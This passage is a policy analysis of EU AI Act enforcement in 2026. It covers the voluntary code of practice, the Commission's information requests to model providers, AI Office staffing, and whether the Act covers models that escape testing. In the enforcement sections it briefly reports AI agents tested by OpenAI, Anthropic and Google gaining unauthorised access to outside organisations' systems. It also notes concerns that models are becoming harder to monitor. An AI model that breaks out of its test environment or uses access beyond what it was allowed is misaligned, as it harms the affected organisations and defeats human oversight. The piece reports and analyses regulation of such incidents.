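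The non-signatory has no code commitments to offer in mitigation. It can argue that its own security measures were adequate without explaining a broken promise, but in this example the argument fails because the measures were poor. If the Commission does question non-signatories more often, it may discover this company's weakness first.

### The case for asking non-signatories more

The Commission justifies the extra requests by saying that the AI Office will have "less of an understanding" of how non-signatories comply. This reason is most convincing for the safety and security chapter, because its signatories send the Office their risk frameworks and model reports and organise their work around measures the Office already knows. A company with its own system has to explain that system first. If a non-signatory discloses little, the Office can also more easily show that it has insufficient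 information, which is the condition for evaluating a model to check compliance.

The argument is weaker for transparency, because a signatory fills in the Model Documentation Form but has to hand over its documentation only on request. Until it asks, the AI Office can learn from the signature which form the company is using, but little about what the company has written there.

A non-signatory can also reduce the difference by sending the AI Office a thorough gap analysis and keeping it up to date. The AI Office may then understand that company better than a signatory that reports late or vaguely, which would remove most of the reason to ask the non-signatory extra questions. Yet the Commission's warning about extra questions covers the model's whole lifecycle. To be consistent with its own reasoning, the Commission should base its requests on the information each company has supplied and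 ask less of a non-signatory that has been open.

Even full cooperation with the code may leave the AI Office without important information about a signatory. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as compliance and safety. For example, a provider decides when it has tested enough, but does not have to disclose this as a decision. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. On this view, more information about providers' judgements would be useful whether or not they sign the code.

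### How voluntary the code is

Critics can reasonably object that the code is becoming compulsory in practice. A company that doesn't sign may still have to compare itself with the code, answer more questions and do without one possible reason for a lower fine. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects providers to have signed the code or be "complying with its three chapters another way". That phrase is Mätzler's own and goes further than the Act, which requires non-signatories to comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 55 by any adequate means. If the AI Office came to treat every departure from the code as a failing, non-signatories would have no real alternative to following it.

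The Act gives the Commission good grounds for saying that the code is voluntary. Under Article 56, the AI Office "may invite" providers to adhere to a code but cannot make them do so. The Commission has also lost its power to give a code general validity, which was the most obvious way to extend this one to companies that had not signed. The Act itself, rather than the code, requires companies to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Office would need to ask how a company met its duties even if no code existed.

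The code is legally voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it faces extra work to show compliance, and how much depends on what the AI Office accepts as adequate. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ gives an example of an adequate alternative measure, so a company considering this route cannot easily estimate the work involved. This favours companies with large legal teams, such as Meta, over small developers that might have equally good reasons to do things differently.

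Another objection is that a signature does not show how a company behaves, since a company can sign before it has implemented anything and withdraw when it likes. Yet the European Commission extends more trust to signatories before it has seen whether they are transparent. It reasons in paragraph 94 that companies which sign "will be transparent" and will "therefore" benefit from more trust.

The Commission promises to monitor whether signatories adhere to the code, and when setting fines, it may give them credit only for commitments they have implemented. Signing also gives the AI Office specific commitments to check, which is easier than judging a company against the general wording of the Act. But these safeguards work only if the Office does the checking. With limited staff, it may be tempted to check signatories less closely, and a company with poor practices would then benefit from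 signing as much as a careful one.

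## The first enforcement steps since August 2026

In the first year of the duties, before the Commission could enforce them, the AI Office relied on informal contact with providers. Mätzler, who represented model providers in dealings with the Office, found its approach very cooperative. The Office also launched complaint and whistleblower channels and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

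The European Commission first used its new enforcement powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect, when it sent providers letters titled "Simple request for information". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, discussed the requests two days later in an interview in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Other outlets covered them only in September, so some accounts date the requests about a week too late.

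### Two sets of questions

Virkkunen described two sets of requests. One set, about safety and security, went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. The Commission asked how they protect their models, and the buildings and machines that house them, from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

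In the other set, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Virkkunen, it contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

In Mätzler's slightly different account, providers of models with systemic risk received "additional questions" on Article 55. This suggests that at least some of them also had to answer general questions, so the two groups of recipients may overlap.

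By August, many developers had published only sketchy training summaries or none, as Euractiv had already reported. Anyone can see when a summary is missing, but its absence does not prove a breach, because developers of older models have until August 2027 to publish one. The Commission therefore has to establish when each model reached the market before it can accuse the developer of a breach.

Euractiv expects the Commission to send a second request before it fines a company for not replying, although the Act does not require one.

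### OpenAI and Anthropic

Over the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that Anthropic was testing gained access to the systems of three other organisations.

The Commission's public tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", but he did not say that it planned to recall any particular model. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with specific incidents.

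At that point the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. By 9 October the news agency dpa-AFX had reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from both. Virkkunen told the scientific panel the same day that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The two companies may have been among the August recipients, or the Commission may have written to them later.

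Both had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent its formal requests.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

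Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents, whether or not the Commission asks. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on another episode, which the company had publicly acknowledged two days earlier. Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known of the episode for weeks.

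According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. This is the clearest sign so far that a signatory may have broken a duty in the Act as well as a commitment in the code. The incident happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August, but the report was still missing on that date, so the Commission can pursue the matter under its guidelines. OpenAI could argue that the Act does not cover what its models do during testing.

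### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. He thinks the legislators never foresaw the problem. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports his comments and the Commission's answer.

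In September the Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, applies across a model's whole lifecycle, including training. In October an unnamed Commission official was more cautious, telling Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

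The two statements can both be true if the duties apply throughout development, including testing, but the Commission chooses to enforce them only after an accident in which something gets out.

The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 lists a model's development among the sources of systemic risk that a provider must assess, and Article 52 can require a company to notify the Commission of a model it has not finished training. It would be odd for the legislators to write these provisions if the Act covered nothing that happens before release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models a company never releases publicly.

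The official's test is harder to find in the law. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. A model that breaks into a European customer's data has affected the market without being placed on it. The Commission would have to persuade the Court of Justice that an effect on the market is enough, or that the exemption for testing ends when a model leaves the test environment. The Commission's case looks stronger if the company later releases the model in the EU, since the company then clearly has to account for risks it discovered during development.

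Under the Commission's theory, the location of the damage is decisive. Euronews noted that the Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU. It is less clear whether Anthropic's incidents did too, which may explain why the Commission asked both companies in November where the EU was affected.

The Commission can ask most of its questions without winning this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, and it can ask how they secure and monitor those models. The argument would matter if the Commission tried to fine a company for the escape itself or for failing to report it.

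### Did signing make a difference?

OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests even though they had signed the code. It is much harder to tell whether signatories receive fewer requests than other companies.

Virkkunen said some providers did not receive the safety questions because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them in recent months. She did not mention the code when she explained how the Commission had chosen the recipients. Cornelißen, relying on the news service Agence Europe, likewise reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. The copyright requests followed from a missing summary or an unanswered question. On this account, the Commission chose companies because it lacked information about them.

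That could still favour signatories. They report to the AI Office and meet with it in the Signatory Taskforce, so they are more likely to be in close dialogue with it. The Commission could therefore leave most of them alone without checking who had signed.

The experience of OpenAI and Anthropic fits this explanation. The Commission said it was in close contact with both companies, and both had volunteered documents, but it sent formal requests because those documents did not give the Office all the information it wanted.

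More than 30 companies received copyright requests, and the Commission's September list has 21 full signatories, so at least ten recipients were not full signatories on that list. But many providers have not signed, so non-signatories would probably make up a good part of any large group. Comparing how often signatories and non-signatories received requests would require the names of the recipients and the number of providers on the EU market, and the Commission has published neither.

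Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them in August. Meta is the best-known company to have refused the code. If it received the safety questions and Google did not, that would be some evidence that signing matters, although the difference could also reflect how much each company had already told the AI Office. Google disclosed on 18 September that one of its models had accessed the systems of three companies during a test. No coverage up to early December mentions a formal request from the Commission to Google about this.

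The replies are also unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company avoided further questions by providing a gap analysis, or whether the AI Office accepted any company's alternative measures as adequate.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept the promises they made in the code. These include reassessing risks after a serious incident, reporting cyber incidents and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The Commission's November questions about changes to risk assessment and security cover many of the same topics. The replies should therefore help it judge whether the two companies followed the code, even if that was not why it asked.

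### Staff

The AI Office had more than 140 employees before enforcement began, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Virkkunen gave this information in a parliamentary reply, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The AI Office's 140 staff include people who do other work, so its safety unit is the closer comparison, and that unit has about a quarter of the recommended number. Some of the Office's copyright and transparency staff should count too, so the real shortfall is probably somewhat smaller than this comparison implies.

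The unit does not seem to have grown much since. In late September, The New York Times reported that it had about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

About 40 people can read the replies of a handful of advanced developers, but checking whether the replies are true takes far more work, because the staff would have to test models and inspect security systems themselves or find independent experts to do it. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, Pour Demain and several other organisations argued that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computation and test results. Pour Demain had already campaigned for a larger AI Office, but the unreported RubyGems incident illustrates the problem. The public learned of that attack from outside researchers, four months after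 it happened. The scientific panel has also raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported.

Politicians disagree about what is holding enforcement back. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, blamed the Commission's working methods, which he considers unsuited to fast-moving events. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, told Soares that the powers are adequate but that the AI Office needs political backing, money and expertise to use them.

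### The position in early December

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had publicly gone no further than asking for information.

| Step | Publicly reported use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Formal requests for information | Yes, from 24 August |
| Evaluation of a model under Article 92 | None |
| Measures under Article 93, including a recall | None |
| Formal proceedings | None |
| Fine | None |

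The Commission could be evaluating models without having announced it. According to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. But Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the Commission had the power to demand it, so these tests do not show that the Commission has used Article 92.

The Commission may soon open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 December it was "currently assessing" the two companies' replies, and Bloomberg had reported that investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. That would be about four months after the Commission's powers took effect, a pace similar to its first case under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories of the code,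 would then be the first companies to face formal proceedings over general-purpose models.
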